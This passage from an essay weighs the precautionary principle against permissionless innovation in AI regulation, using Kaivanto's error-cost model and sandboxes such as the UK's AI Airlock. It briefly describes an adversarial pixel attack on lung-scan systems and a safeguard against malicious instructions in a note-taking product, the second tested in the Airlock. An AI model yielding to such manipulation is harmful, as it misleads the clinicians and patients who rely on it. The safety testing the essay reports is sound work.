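| Delay | Medium: customers spot single errors quickly, but a pattern may take years to emerge | Low: people miss the help at once |
| Voluntariness | High: people without an agent still have to deal with other people's | High: people who want an agent cannot have one |
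| Fairness | Medium: the seller profits, while outsiders may bear some losses | High: people who struggle with forms lose most |
| Burden on posterity | Low | Low |

Both columns contain two high ratings, so both dangers pass the filter and deserve investigation. The filter does not show which is worse, but it does suggest where to look for a remedy. If only a few people use agents, the counters and phone lines stay open, and the irreversibility rating falls to low. A government could aim for the same result by requiring important services to keep a human option, which would be much less burdensome than a ban.

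### Precaution in clinical decision support

RECIPES, an EU-funded project that ran from 2019 to 2022, looked at precaution in ten areas of innovation. One case study covered clinical decision support systems, which do things like warn doctors about dangerous drug combinations or suggest treatments. RECIPES found that the precautionary principle may apply to these systems, but "only in specific circumstances". A program that does harmless administrative work needs little precaution, whereas a faulty program that helps a government fight a pandemic could hurt a great many people.

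According to RECIPES, an AI system can behave in complex and uncertain ways, especially if it uses unsupervised learning. The Rathenau Institute's longer account of the same case, *The precautionary principle and clinical decision support systems in healthcare*, explains that such a system sometimes finds patterns whose basis people cannot determine afterwards. It also warns that an attacker could change a few pixels in a lung scan and make a system detect a disease that is not there. This danger also applies to supervised learning, since a program that names diseases has usually learned from labelled scans.

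Hospitals add uncertainty because a system has to fit changing rules and the habits of different staff. People also disagree about what makes a medical decision good. The Rathenau Institute describes an American program that was meant to find patients who would need extra care. Black patients had cost less in the past because they had less access to care, and the program gave white patients priority over equally ill Black patients. A test of how well the program predicted costs might not have revealed the problem, so someone had to ask whether cost was a fair measure of need.

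RECIPES suggests limiting the procedures in which hospitals may use a system and deciding how much human oversight important decisions need. The Rathenau Institute also wants developers to involve medical staff early, and would accept a temporary ban in some cases. Human oversight is weak when a doctor cannot see the basis for a recommendation, because she can only compare it with her own judgement. The system adds nothing if she always follows her own judgement, but always deferring to it removes the protection that oversight is meant to provide.

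*Guidance on the application of the precautionary principle in the EU* (Oldervoll, Asenova and colleagues, 2022) gives the project's general advice. It recommends using precaution as a "compass" while researchers are still choosing what to develop, and as a legal "safeguard" once there are reasonable grounds for concern. It also recommends that precaution shape risk assessment itself. Officials often apply precaution only after the assessment, but a narrow assessment may already have left out the uncertainty that would have justified precaution.

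Oldervoll and colleagues limit when precaution applies. Officials need some scientific analysis before they act, although the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2021 that "an exhaustive risk assessment cannot be required". If regulators can reliably measure a risk, they should set an acceptable level and enforce it as usual. A program that reads X-rays with a stable, well-tested error rate would therefore not need precaution.

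### What the exam regulator could not see alone

Supporters of this view often call for knowledge from many disciplines and from ordinary people. *Complex systems perspective in assessing risks in artificial intelligence* (Kondor, Hafez and colleagues, 2024) uses the British school exams of 2020 to show what using such knowledge would involve.

The government cancelled the exams because of COVID-19, but students still needed grades for jobs and university places. Teachers' predictions would have given the top grade, A*, to 13.9% of entries, compared with 7.7% before. Ofqual, the exams regulator, thought these grades would be unfair, partly because some schools might be more generous than others. It built a statistical model from past results and asked each school to rank its students in every subject. The model was much simpler than a modern AI model, but Kondor and colleagues define AI to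 include any complex information system that can make decisions on a large scale.

Imagine that a simplified version of the model grades students at a school where nobody has ever got more than a B in chemistry. This year the school has a brilliant student, Aisha. The ranking shows that she is first but not how far ahead she is, and the school's past results contain no A, so she gets a B.

People raised this problem when Ofqual consulted the public, and Ofqual also tested its model for bias in advance. Even so, about 40% of students received at least one grade lower than they could reasonably have expected. The low grades were concentrated in schools in disadvantaged areas, and private schools gained most. After protests, the government replaced the calculated grades with the teachers' grades.

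Valerie Hafez explains in TU Graz's *Experts Urge Complex Systems Approach to Assess A.I. Risks* (2024) that the designers feared grade inflation and a loss of trust in the results, while teachers feared the long-term effects of a grade that was too low. A statistician can measure how often a model is wrong, but a teacher may know which students have improved since their last test, and an admissions officer knows whether a university can hold a place open for a year. Ofqual needed all of this information to judge how much harm a wrong grade would do.

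Kondor and colleagues recommend "competency groups", small groups of experts and affected people who work on a problem together. In one British community, residents had blocked the government's plans for flood defences. A group of residents and scientists re-examined the flood models and proposed storing water upstream, an approach that later became popular across the region. Kondor and colleagues think that students, parents and teachers could have experimented with a simulation of the grading model in the same way. They admit that such groups take a lot of time, and they would reserve them for large systems.

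The flood case is encouraging, but it is a single case from a place whose residents were easy to identify. In the exam case, Ofqual had heard the objection to rankings and went ahead anyway. Gathering knowledge is therefore not enough, and a wider investigation helps only if someone with power has to respond to the findings.

Simulations can also reveal a harm before anyone suffers it. Kondor and colleagues modelled a professional network of 2,000 people, 30% of them from a minority, in which people tended to connect with others like themselves. An algorithm ranked the members by their connections, and in each round a few people formed new links, mostly to high-ranked members. After 60 rounds, the minority's share of the top tenth of the ranking had fallen from 23.4% to 21.8%. The change is small and follows from rules the modellers chose. In the Swiss team's terms, the result makes a mechanism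 more plausible but does not show how much harm that mechanism does in real networks.

### Objections and replies

Critics can object that the whole method depends on expert judgement. The Swiss team chose the ratings themselves, after listening to the workshops, and some of their choices look odd. They give car accidents as an example of an irreversible risk, yet they rated an increase in traffic accidents as barely irreversible, if at all. They also dropped the commercial fight for people's attention and the loss of social contacts, both of which are now among the most common complaints about smartphones and social media. (They did keep distraction, as a cause of stress.)

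Using more experts would only partly help. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study (a structured survey of expert opinion) with 272 participants. A panel of that size reduces the influence of any one person's quirks but cannot correct a mistake that most experts share.

Stirling replies that ordinary risk assessment also depends on value judgements, such as how much protection is enough, and tends to obscure them by expressing the result as a number. This is a good but limited reply. Because Hilty and colleagues published their ratings, anyone can find the odd ones and dispute them, which makes errors easier to correct but doesn't make the original ratings more reliable.

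A workshop cannot list a danger that nobody there imagines. Hilty and colleagues concede this and say that the risks they missed might be the most important. They add that every other method has the same limitation. Stirling recommends monitoring, using a diverse range of technologies, and preferring technologies that people can change or withdraw. That preference seems right, but it protects people from unknown harms only if they notice the harm in time to act.

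The investigation might also never end, since each answer can raise new questions. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* observes that precautionary approaches have rarely provided definite rules for making decisions. Stirling admits that they take more money, attention and time. He proposes screening cases first, so that familiar risks get an ordinary assessment and only the hardest cases get a full precautionary investigation. Screening reduces the number of long investigations but does not show when to stop one. A regulator could fix that by setting a deadline and announcing in advance which findings would lead to approval, limits or refusal.

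Hilty and colleagues set themselves the rule that anyone who considers blocking a use of a technology must judge the risks of not having it by the same criteria. This rule is the best safeguard against endless delay, but their own article does not fully follow it. Although the workshops listed opportunities alongside many of the risks, the team left these opportunities out when they applied the filter.

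Even if people follow the rule, the criteria tend to favour waiting, because a government that holds a technology back can usually allow it later. That is fair when people lose little by waiting. But a patient who dies while a hospital is still studying a diagnostic program cannot benefit from it later, so an honest rating for irreversibility would sometimes count against delay.

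## The view that AI should be allowed until harm is shown

A central argument for allowing AI by default is that people lose out while officials deliberate. These people are easy to overlook because nobody can name the patient whom a delayed program would have saved. Supporters conclude that developers should be free to release an AI system unless someone shows that it does serious harm.

### Three versions of the same default

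Adam Thierer, a fellow at the R Street Institute, an American think tank, calls his version of this view "permissionless innovation". In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he compares the choice to traffic lights. A red light means developers need permission before they try something new, while a green light means they may go ahead, and courts and regulators deal with any harm afterwards.

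In *The Proactionary Principle*, the philosopher Max More (2005) proposes a rule for all technology that puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction. Under this rule, officials should consider a restriction only if the possible harm is both severe and reasonably likely, and they should count the benefits people would lose. More also wants them to treat natural and technological risks alike, so that a death from an untreated disease matters as much as a death from a new drug. They should plan to revisit each decision, a requirement that More's first draft did not include.

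Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another American think tank, apply an "innovation principle" to AI in ITIF's *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They argue that the great majority of innovations are beneficial and carry only modest, reversible risks. Governments should therefore encourage innovation, and regulate only where markets, courts and existing laws will not prevent more than minor harm. (The European Commission uses the same name for something milder, a check on how a proposed rule would affect innovation.)

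Most innovations are plausibly beneficial, but that doesn't settle how to treat the next one. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 inventions each bring society a benefit of 1, and the last one causes a loss of 2,000. Then 99.9% of inventions are beneficial, yet society ends up worse off by 1,001. Castro and McLaughlin partly accepted this point, because they thought precaution made sense for nuclear power, where a mistake could be catastrophic. But they didn't think AI belonged in that category, and dismissed Elon Musk's warnings about it as "nonsense". That looks overconfident now that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have also given grave warnings.

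### What precaution might cost

ITIF's ten arguments fall into four groups. The first is that precaution makes AI slower and more expensive to develop. New York required police supervision of driverless car tests and made companies pay for it, and very few companies tested there. Approval before sale is especially awkward for a system that keeps learning, since every change might need a new approval. Start-ups suffer most because they have the least money to prove that a product is safe.

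The second group concerns the quality and use of AI. Castro and McLaughlin argue that systems whose decisions people can explain are often less accurate. Their example is Deep Patient, which researchers at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York trained on the records of 700,000 patients. It predicted schizophrenia and other diseases well, but its developers could not easily explain individual predictions. Castro and McLaughlin would judge such a system by whether patients later develop the diseases it predicts. They also think a right to human review would remove much of the benefit of automation. In one test, 20 lawyers took an average of 92 minutes to check five confidentiality agreements and were 85% accurate, while an AI system took 26 seconds and was 94% accurate.

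The third kind of burden falls on consumers, who pay higher prices and have fewer products to choose from. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before they record someone's face or fingerprints, so Nest does not offer its doorbell's face-recognition feature there. The fourth falls on whole countries, which might lose economic growth, social benefits such as faster searches for trafficking victims, and military strength relative to China.

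These examples show that rules can have drawbacks, but Castro and McLaughlin say little about how rules benefit people. They count the missing doorbell feature as a loss to people in Illinois without counting the value of deciding who may record one's face. Checking outcomes is good advice for Deep Patient, since a patient either develops the disease or doesn't. It works less well when a program sorts people into groups and there is no correct grouping to compare with, or when the outcome takes twenty years to appear.

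### Why a strong principle forbids everything

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Cass Sunstein (2003) objects to the principle's strong form on logical grounds rather than for its cost. He takes it to require regulation of every possible danger to people or the environment, even when the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. But regulation can also create such dangers. If both regulating and not regulating might cause harm, the principle forbids both.

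Suppose doctors at a hospital miss 15 strokes a year, and a program that reads brain scans would miss 10. The strong form of the precautionary principle seems to forbid the program, because patients may die when it makes a mistake. It also seems to forbid rejecting the program, because the hospital would then miss five more strokes a year.

Sunstein gives several cases in which precaution can create risks. Slow approval of medicines protects patients from dangerous drugs but denies them useful ones. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. An American official worried that strict limits on arsenic in tap water would make some local suppliers too expensive, so that people would dig private wells containing even more arsenic. Thierer and Andrea O'Sullivan make a similar argument about driverless cars in *Counterpoint*, published in Communications of the ACM. They cite an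 estimate that a regulatory delay of 5% could lead to 15,500 additional deaths.

Sunstein thinks people find the strong principle workable only because they overlook some risks. They feel a loss more strongly than a missed gain, worry most about dangers that come easily to mind, and assume that nature is benign. A person who remembers a news story about a faulty medical program may not think of the patients whom tired doctors misdiagnose every week.

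Sunstein's objection that the strong principle "leads in no direction at all" is no more a reason to allow a system by default than to ban it. He also calls the weak form sensible and suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify research, stronger evidence might justify a public warning, and still stronger evidence might justify controls.

### Limiting the principle to defined conditions

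Defenders of precaution reply that Sunstein attacks a principle few people hold. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the economist Alan Randall finds two hidden assumptions in Sunstein's objection. One is that any risk triggers the principle, whereas most versions require a serious danger. The other is that the risks of acting and not acting are about equal, which they usually are not. Randall's reply defends the weak form of the principle, but the Wingspread statement covers any threat of harm, so Sunstein's objection still applies to that statement if it is read literally.

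The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offers a more exact answer. He adapts conditions from John Rawls, a theorist of justice, under which people may reasonably choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad:

- nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities;
- people care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options have outcomes that people could not accept;
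- the threats are realistic.

Gardiner illustrates the idea with a choice between two gambles. In one you either win $100 or get shot, and in the other you either win $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second gamble is clearly more sensible, because an extra $50 isn't worth the danger of being shot.

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, accepts this reasoning but doubts that it often applies. Where the cautious option gives up almost nothing, he says, the advice is trivial. For AI, eliminating every worst case would also eliminate extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. His example is a technology that might bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million a year at worst. A government that looked only at the worst case would ban it, which seems foolish even if nobody knows the odds.

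Sunstein is right about AI as a whole, but governments rarely have to accept or reject all of it at once. Gardiner's conditions fit some narrower measures well. If a company stops its chatbot from giving detailed help with making a contagious virus, most users lose nothing they care about, and the restriction avoids an unacceptable danger. Sunstein's own test also supports this restriction. He asks how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people give up to avoid it.

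Philosophers also dispute whether one rule can capture precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that several practices from navigation match people's intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's single principle does. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) describes a less absolute approach, in which people give the worst case extra weight but still consider the other outcomes. This approach seems a better guide for AI, whose dangers and benefits may both be very large.

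### Learning from error

Supporters of permission by default also draw on an older argument that people become safer through trial and error. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made this argument in a letter to the magazine *American Scientist* after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Wildavsky (1979), in *Trial Without Error*, argues that people who may not try anything until they know how it will turn out can never do anything new. Early models of a machine are rarely reliable, and engineers improve them by finding out what goes wrong. With fewer trials, more faults stay undiscovered.

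Wildavsky contrasts anticipation, which means preventing harm before it happens, with resilience, the ability to recover from unexpected harm. People can imagine far more harms than occur, and money spent on preventing harms that never occur is not available for recovering from one that nobody expected.

Suppose a hospital lists 200 ways in which an AI scheduling agent might fail. Guarding against each would cost $5,000, or $1 million in total. Perhaps only three failures happen, and one of them wasn't on the list. For $100,000, the hospital could instead pay someone to watch the agent, switch it off when something goes wrong and run the schedule by hand. That would help with all three failures, including the unlisted one.

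Thierer treats unpredictability as an argument against precaution. He says most failures of algorithms will be mundane and hard to foresee, and that developers constantly change their systems. A regulator who writes rules in advance will therefore restrict some systems because of problems that never arise, and miss problems that nobody imagined. He thinks trying harder to predict problems would not help much, because only experience reveals certain faults. Taleb and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that people who can't predict what a complex system will do should keep it away from anything whose loss would be unacceptable.

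The American Enterprise Institute's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) takes a similar position on the models behind chatbots. It argues that the usual risk frameworks, which were designed for older kinds of AI, don't suit these models, and that regulators should write rules for particular applications. Such rules can be precise, but if a medical system and a bank's system rely on the same model and so share a fault, a regulator who looks only at medical uses may not notice that the bank's system has it too.

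Thierer is right about the limits of prediction, but trial and error works only if people survive the errors and can learn from them. Taleb and colleagues also favour small, local experiments, so much of their disagreement with Thierer is about which AI systems can fail without causing everything else to fail.

Wildavsky would guard against the most likely and most dangerous harms and rely on the resilience that comes from variety to cope with the rest. He opposed a ban on nuclear power, but said he would want to limit it if it were about to dominate the energy industry, because a country with several sources of energy can cope if one fails. By the same reasoning, a single AI model that ran most hospitals and banks would need limits even before it had hurt anyone.

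He also warned that safety rules can reduce variety. If only large organisations can afford to comply, small competitors disappear and everyone depends on the same few suppliers. This is a good reason to design rules that are cheap to follow and to exempt small, low-risk projects, but a weaker reason to avoid rules altogether, since a few companies can come to dominate an industry even without such rules.

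### Watching closely and acting fast

The essay *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (prof serious, October 2026) tries to combine learning from experience with faster protection. It supports engineering standards and laws where there is a credible technical basis for expecting a failure, but opposes rules based on conjecture about what AI might one day do. Its author is a chartered engineer who works on complex software and writes under the name prof serious.

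Its most interesting argument is that officials restrict a technology because they don't understand its risks, the restriction prevents the experiments that would help them understand, and the remaining uncertainty then seems to justify the restriction. Engineers may also build their systems around an early rule, so its effects last long after a government repeals it. And officials who have passed an ambitious law may feel they have dealt with AI and stop looking for ordinary problems.

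A ban on research or testing does risk this circle, but some restrictions produce evidence. Requiring a medical trial before a product can be sold delays the product, but the trial provides evidence that the company might not otherwise have collected.

Instead of speculative rules, prof serious proposes an observatory with enough technical experts to study how people use AI and detect new harms. It would have access to relevant data, collect reports of incidents and near misses, and give affected people a way to report problems. It would have a direct route to bodies that can quickly order changes to a system or restrict a use. These bodies could act on evidence from tests and near misses before anyone is hurt, and on evidence from actual use before a problem becomes widespread.

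Suppose an AI agent at a pharmacy orders ten times the right dose of a drug and a pharmacist catches the mistake. Nobody was harmed, so there may be nothing to sue over. Under the essay's proposal, the pharmacy would report the near miss, and the observatory could check whether the same agent was making the same mistake elsewhere.

The proposal is clearly better than waiting for lawsuits, but it also moves towards precaution. Companies may not share embarrassing data voluntarily, so a government would probably have to pass a reporting law before it knew which harms would appear. It would also need to give an agency emergency powers and hire experts in advance. Stirling counts monitoring among the measures that precaution can recommend, and the weak form of the principle would easily justify an observatory. The remaining disagreement is whether officials should also restrict some systems before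 the observatory detects a problem.

### What supporters concede

Supporters of permission by default accept more regulation than one would expect from their slogans. Thierer would allow the strictest precautionary controls where a harm is, for example, highly probable, irreversible or catastrophic. He thinks autonomous weapons meet this test and some police profiling may too. Because he joins the conditions with "or", irreversible harm would be enough on its own, so the exception is much wider than it appears from his general argument.

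ITIF accepts safety standards for driverless cars and wants regulators in fields such as medicine and aviation to deal with AI there. It opposes holding AI to a higher standard than people. It thinks a driverless car should have to be safer than a human driver, but not perfectly safe. Castro and McLaughlin also support trials. They mention a six-month trial in Hungary, Latvia and Greece of a system that analysed travellers' facial gestures at the border. The system could not stop anyone from crossing, so its mistakes could not keep an innocent traveller out.

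Supporters of this view would protect people mainly by holding operators accountable after harm. Regulators would ask whether a system injured anyone and whether its operator had adequate controls and remedied the harm. Penalties would rise with the operator's negligence and the severity of the harm. Thierer adds product recalls, consumer protection law and lawsuits. In R Street Institute's *Applying the Precautionary Principle to AI Will Kill Tech Progress*, he calls for rules that rely on "actual evidence of harm" and treat new algorithms as innocent until proven guilty.

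Accountability works only if it falls on whoever can prevent the harm. Castro and McLaughlin would hold the operator responsible, not the developer. A hospital that used a model with a hidden fault would therefore pay for the harm, although perhaps only the developer could find and fix the fault. Communications of the ACM's *Counterpoint* also recommends wider legal immunity for intermediaries when other people misuse their services. It is hard to argue both that liability makes advance rules unnecessary and that more companies should be exempt from it.

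### Whether harm shows early and stays small

Permission by default depends on the assumption that people will notice harm while it is still small enough to correct. This assumption is reasonable for many products. If a shopping assistant recommends the wrong size of shoe, the customer notices at once and sends the shoes back.

Rare harms are different, because they are hard to detect while a system has few users. Suppose a company tries a system on 10,000 people and none of them comes to harm. This is only limited evidence of safety, because the true rate of harm could still be 2 in 10,000. At that rate, the system would harm about 20,000 people if 100 million used it. A gradual release would help, because the system would harm only about 20 people by the time it had 100,000 users, and that might be enough for an observatory to see a pattern. But the company would have to pause at that size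 to check for harm, and pausing before anyone has shown harm is a precaution.

Slow harms cause a similar problem. If a system's user base doubles every three months and the harm takes two years to appear, the system will by then have 256 times as many users as at the start. Asbestos is the standard example of a harm that people recognised too late. Sunstein himself cites a collection of cases, including asbestos, in which governments responded too slowly to real risks.

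Some people never find out that a system has harmed them. The American health program that gave white patients priority over equally ill Black patients did not tell anyone they had lost their place. Lawsuits are a poor remedy for such harm, because people have to suspect an injury before they sue. An observatory with access to the data would be much more likely to detect it.

Noticing a harm is also not enough if people can no longer stop it, for instance because thousands of users have already downloaded the model. Supporters can answer that they make exceptions for catastrophic and irreversible cases. But then someone has to decide before release which systems qualify, and that takes some of the foresight that Thierer and Wildavsky distrust. It doesn't take a full forecast, because a regulator who can't predict how an AI agent will fail may still be able to find out whether it controls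 a shop's stock or a city's water supply.

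## The view that both kinds of mistake should be weighed

Anyone who decides before release which AI systems to restrict will sometimes make mistakes. Strict precaution guards against wrongly allowing a harmful system (a Type II error), almost regardless of what else is lost. Permission by default mostly guards against wrongly blocking a beneficial one (a Type I error). The economist Kim Kaivanto argues that regulators should quantify the harm from both.

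Kaivanto concludes that the weak forms of the precautionary principle and the innovation principle are compatible. The Rio wording calls for cost-effective measures, so anyone applying it has to count both the expense of a measure and the benefits people lose because of it. The innovation principle comes from a group of European companies that has promoted it since 2013. Under the group's wording, whenever EU institutions consider a new rule, "the impact on innovation should be fully assessed and addressed". On a modest reading, officials only have to count lost innovation among a rule's disadvantages, which the weak precautionary principle already requires.

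But the word "addressed" is ambiguous. It could mean that officials must prevent every bad effect on innovation, in which case no harm would be large enough to justify a rule that slows innovation. Some critics think corporate lobbyists promote the principle to neutralise precaution. Kaivanto defends only the modest reading, and treats ITIF's version as the mirror image of the strongest form of precaution.

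### How a test separates safe systems from harmful ones

Kaivanto's method comes from signal detection theory, which radar engineers used to decide how strong a blip must be before an operator treats it as an aircraft.

Suppose a regulator gives every new AI system a test that produces a danger score. Safe systems score 0 on average and harmful ones score higher, but scores vary within each group. A chart of the results would show two overlapping bell curves. The distance between their peaks, measured in standard deviations (the usual measure of spread), is called d′ ("d-prime").

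If d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the test does no better than chance. A randomly chosen harmful system scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one about 76% of the time if d′ is 1, 92% if d′ is 2, and 98% if d′ is 3.

The regulator blocks every system that scores above a cut-off on its test. A lower cut-off blocks more of the harmful systems but also more of the safe ones. Moving the cut-off therefore only exchanges one kind of error for the other, and the regulator needs a better test to reduce both.

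### Where to put the cut-off

The best cut-off depends on what each error costs. C_allow is the extra cost of allowing a harmful system instead of blocking it, and C_block is the extra cost of blocking a safe system instead of allowing it. If p is the probability that a system with a given score is harmful, blocking it has the lower expected cost when

p × C_allow > (1 − p) × C_block

Suppose 10% of new systems are harmful, and wrongly allowing a system does 90 times as much harm as wrongly blocking one. Blocking a system is then the better choice whenever its chance of being harmful is above 1/91 (about 1.1%). A regulator without a test would have to block every system, because each has a 10% chance of being harmful. A test is useful only if it can identify systems whose chance of being harmful is below 1.1%.

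If the two bell curves have the same width, the best cut-off is

x* = (1/d′) [ln(C_block/C_allow) + ln(P_safe/P_harm) + d′²/2]

Here P_safe and P_harm are the shares of safe and harmful systems, and ln is the natural logarithm. The rule is to block any system that scores above x*. If both errors are equally bad and both kinds of system are equally common, the logarithms are zero and the cut-off is d′/2, halfway between the two peaks. The cut-off falls as Type II errors become worse, and rises as harmful systems become rarer.

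With d′ = 1, the example gives

x* = ln(1/90) + ln(9) + ½ ≈ −4.5 + 2.2 + 0.5 = −1.8

The regulator should therefore block even systems that look considerably safer than the average safe system. The table shows the results for 1,000 systems, 900 safe and 100 harmful. One unit of loss is the loss from wrongly blocking one safe system.

| d′ | Best cut-off | Safe systems blocked | Harmful systems caught | Total cost of errors |
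|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.80 | 868 (96%) | 99.7% | 891 |
| 2 | −0.15 | 504 (56%) | 98.4% | 646 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 209 (23%) | 98.8% | 314 |

Allowing all 1,000 systems would produce a loss of 9,000 and blocking them all would produce a loss of 900, so the weakest test is hardly worth having. With the best test, the regulator catches nearly as many harmful systems as with the weakest one but blocks about three quarters fewer safe systems. Because better tests let regulators be cautious while blocking fewer safe systems, a company that complains about cautious regulators has as much reason to pay for better tests as the people who worry about its products.

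Kaivanto also uses the model to explain the need for a precautionary principle. Scientists usually accept a false alarm rate of 5% regardless of what the errors cost, a convention that goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher in the 1920s. If the regulator in the example used that convention with the weakest test, it would block only 45 safe systems but allow about 74 of the 100 harmful ones, at a total cost of roughly 6,700. Kaivanto calls the principle a "patch" for this mismatch between scientific convention and what policymakers need. The patch would be unnecessary if scientists instead reported the probability of harm and officials combined it with the costs.

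### Counting the harm that precaution does

Sunstein's complaint that precaution creates its own risks fits this model. When governments phased out CFCs to protect the ozone layer, manufacturers turned to substitutes. Some were toxic to laboratory animals, and many were more expensive, which slowed the spread of refrigerators in poorer countries. The substitutes also contributed to global warming.

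This kind of harm occurs whether or not the measure turns out to be necessary, so it raises C_block and lowers C_allow by the same amount. In the example, C_block is 1 and C_allow is 90. If blocking a system always does 1 extra unit of harm, they become 2 and 89, and the regulator should block a system only if its chance of being harmful is above 2/91, or 2.2%. This threshold is twice the original but still low.

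Each measure has its own drawbacks, so Kaivanto argues that whether precaution is justified depends on the measure. Banning a program that reads medical scans might lead to too many deaths, while requiring a doctor to confirm its findings might be justified. A regulator can choose among emission limits for pollution. The equivalent for AI is a limit on where and for what purposes people may use a system. If several measures pass the test, Kaivanto would choose the one with the greatest net benefit.

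### When to stop, go or wait

If one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, the cut-off moves so far that the test result hardly matters. When almost every system would fail, the regulator should stop the activity without waiting for more evidence, a case Kaivanto identifies with the weak precautionary principle. When almost every system would pass, the regulator should let the activity go ahead, as the weak innovation principle recommends. Between these extremes, the right decision depends on the evidence, so the regulator should wait and monitor.

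The regulator has to choose what "almost" means. Suppose it says "stop" if even a safe system would have at most a 1% chance of passing, and "go" if even a harmful system would have at most a 1% chance of failing. If 10% of systems are harmful, the limits are as follows:

| d′ | Stop if wrongly allowing costs at least | Go if wrongly blocking costs at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 times as much as wrongly blocking | 1.9 times as much as wrongly allowing |
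| 2 | 7,000 times | 86 times |
| 3 | 870,000 times | 11,000 times |

A system falls in the middle range with all three tests if wrongly allowing it is 90 times as bad as wrongly stopping it. So even a serious danger is not always a reason to stop, because a good test may show which systems are dangerous. A poor test narrows the middle range and gives the regulator less reason to wait.

The formula gives only two results, block or allow. Kaivanto interprets the middle range as "wait and monitor" but does not specify what happens to the system while the regulator waits. Waiting is much like permission if millions of people are using the system, and amounts to a ban if nobody may use it.

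Kaivanto's model includes the value of keeping options open. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued in 1974 that a government that expects to learn more about the value of a wilderness has a reason to postpone building on it, because it can build later but cannot restore the wilderness. In Kaivanto's model, wrongly allowing an irreversible activity counts as a larger loss because it also removes the chance to decide later with a better test.

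### Why a small trial can stay in the middle range

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial of a new product, limited in time and scale. The UK's financial regulator popularised the term in 2016. By 2024 there were 142 active sandboxes worldwide, most of them not specifically for AI. The regulator and the company agree on a plan, and the regulator may relax some rules during the trial.

Kaivanto thinks sandboxes suit both principles. The regulator learns how the product works, which improves d′, and the limits on the trial keep the ratio of the two costs from becoming extreme. The regulator can then stop the product, approve it or ask for changes.

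Reducing the scale of a release does not by itself change the ratio between the harms of the two mistakes. Suppose wrongly releasing a system to a million patients does 1,000 times as much harm as wrongly withholding it. With a test whose discriminability is d′ = 1, the better decision is to withhold the system. A trial with 1,000 patients divides both the possible harm and the possible benefit by 1,000, so the ratio is still 1,000.

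If supervisors can end the trial at the first sign of trouble, and this cuts the harm by a further factor of 100, the ratio falls to 10. Blocking the trial would also mean losing what people could learn from it. If that doubles the loss from blocking, the ratio falls to 5, well inside the middle range. A sandbox therefore works best for harms that appear quickly and can be stopped. It gives little protection against a harm that takes ten years to appear, or a contagious virus that escapes on the first day.

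Regulators must also learn from the trial. According to the OECD, precaution can support innovation if officials regularly improve the rules using what they learn from experiments and gradual expansion.

### The UK's AI Airlock

The UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), opened a sandbox for medical AI called the AI Airlock in spring 2024. The MHRA accepted 4 of 36 applicants for the pilot and 7 of 51 for the second phase, according to Datasphere Initiative's *MHRA* (2026). It launched a third phase on 6 October 2026 and is accepting applications, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock*. This phase focuses on monitoring products after their release.

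The second phase showed how much a test result can depend on the setting. One of the products, Tortus, turns conversations between doctors and patients into clinical notes. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes trials of two safeguards. One, which removes invented content, worked both in a controlled virtual environment and in realistic conditions. The developer designed the other to stop people from manipulating the program with malicious instructions. It greatly reduced output outside the program's intended purpose in the virtual tests but made no significant difference in realistic conditions, because users were not trying to manipulate the program.

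A regulator who relied on the virtual tests would have overestimated the safeguard. In Kaivanto's terms, the d′ that matters is the one for ordinary use, and developers may not know it before release. Tortus also went beyond its intended purpose in about 39% of real notes without active guardrails and in about 20% with them. (That drop is hard to square with the failure of the second safeguard, unless other guardrails were responsible.)

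The Airlock kept these trials separate from patients' treatment and used old or artificial data. A Type II error during the trial therefore had almost no consequences, but the separation and the data also limited what anyone could learn. Participants in the Airlock's workshops expected doctors to check the notes less carefully as they came to trust the program. A trial that lasts about six months and does not affect treatment is unlikely to show how much less carefully they would check. The Airlock's technical experts recommended 6 to 12 months for testing.

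An outside evaluator, Woodnewton, found that participants valued the open discussions with the regulator. Their most consistent concern was that these discussions should lead to clearer guidance and policy changes. Until they do, the Airlock helps a handful of companies more than it helps everyone else.

In September 2026 an independent commission that MHRA had set up proposed something closer to Kaivanto's middle range. According to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), hospitals would first use new medical AI models under close supervision and tight limits, and the models would receive fuller authorisation only after they had proved safe in real use. The commission also wants monitoring to continue for as long as a product is in use. This plan would produce better evidence than the Airlock, but it would expose patients to some risk, so supervisors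 would have to be able to intervene quickly.

### Sandboxes under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires every member state to set up or join at least one AI sandbox, where companies can develop and test a system for a limited time under official supervision, sometimes in real-world conditions. Marcelin (2026), in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, describes slow progress. By a count in August 2025, only Spain had a working sandbox, and 16 of the 27 member states had not announced their plans. Spain's sandbox began with 12 high-risk systems, and the Spanish authority published guidelines based on the experience in December 2025.

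The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but an amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that member states now have until 2 August 2027, and that the EU's AI Office may set up its own sandbox that gives priority to smaller companies.

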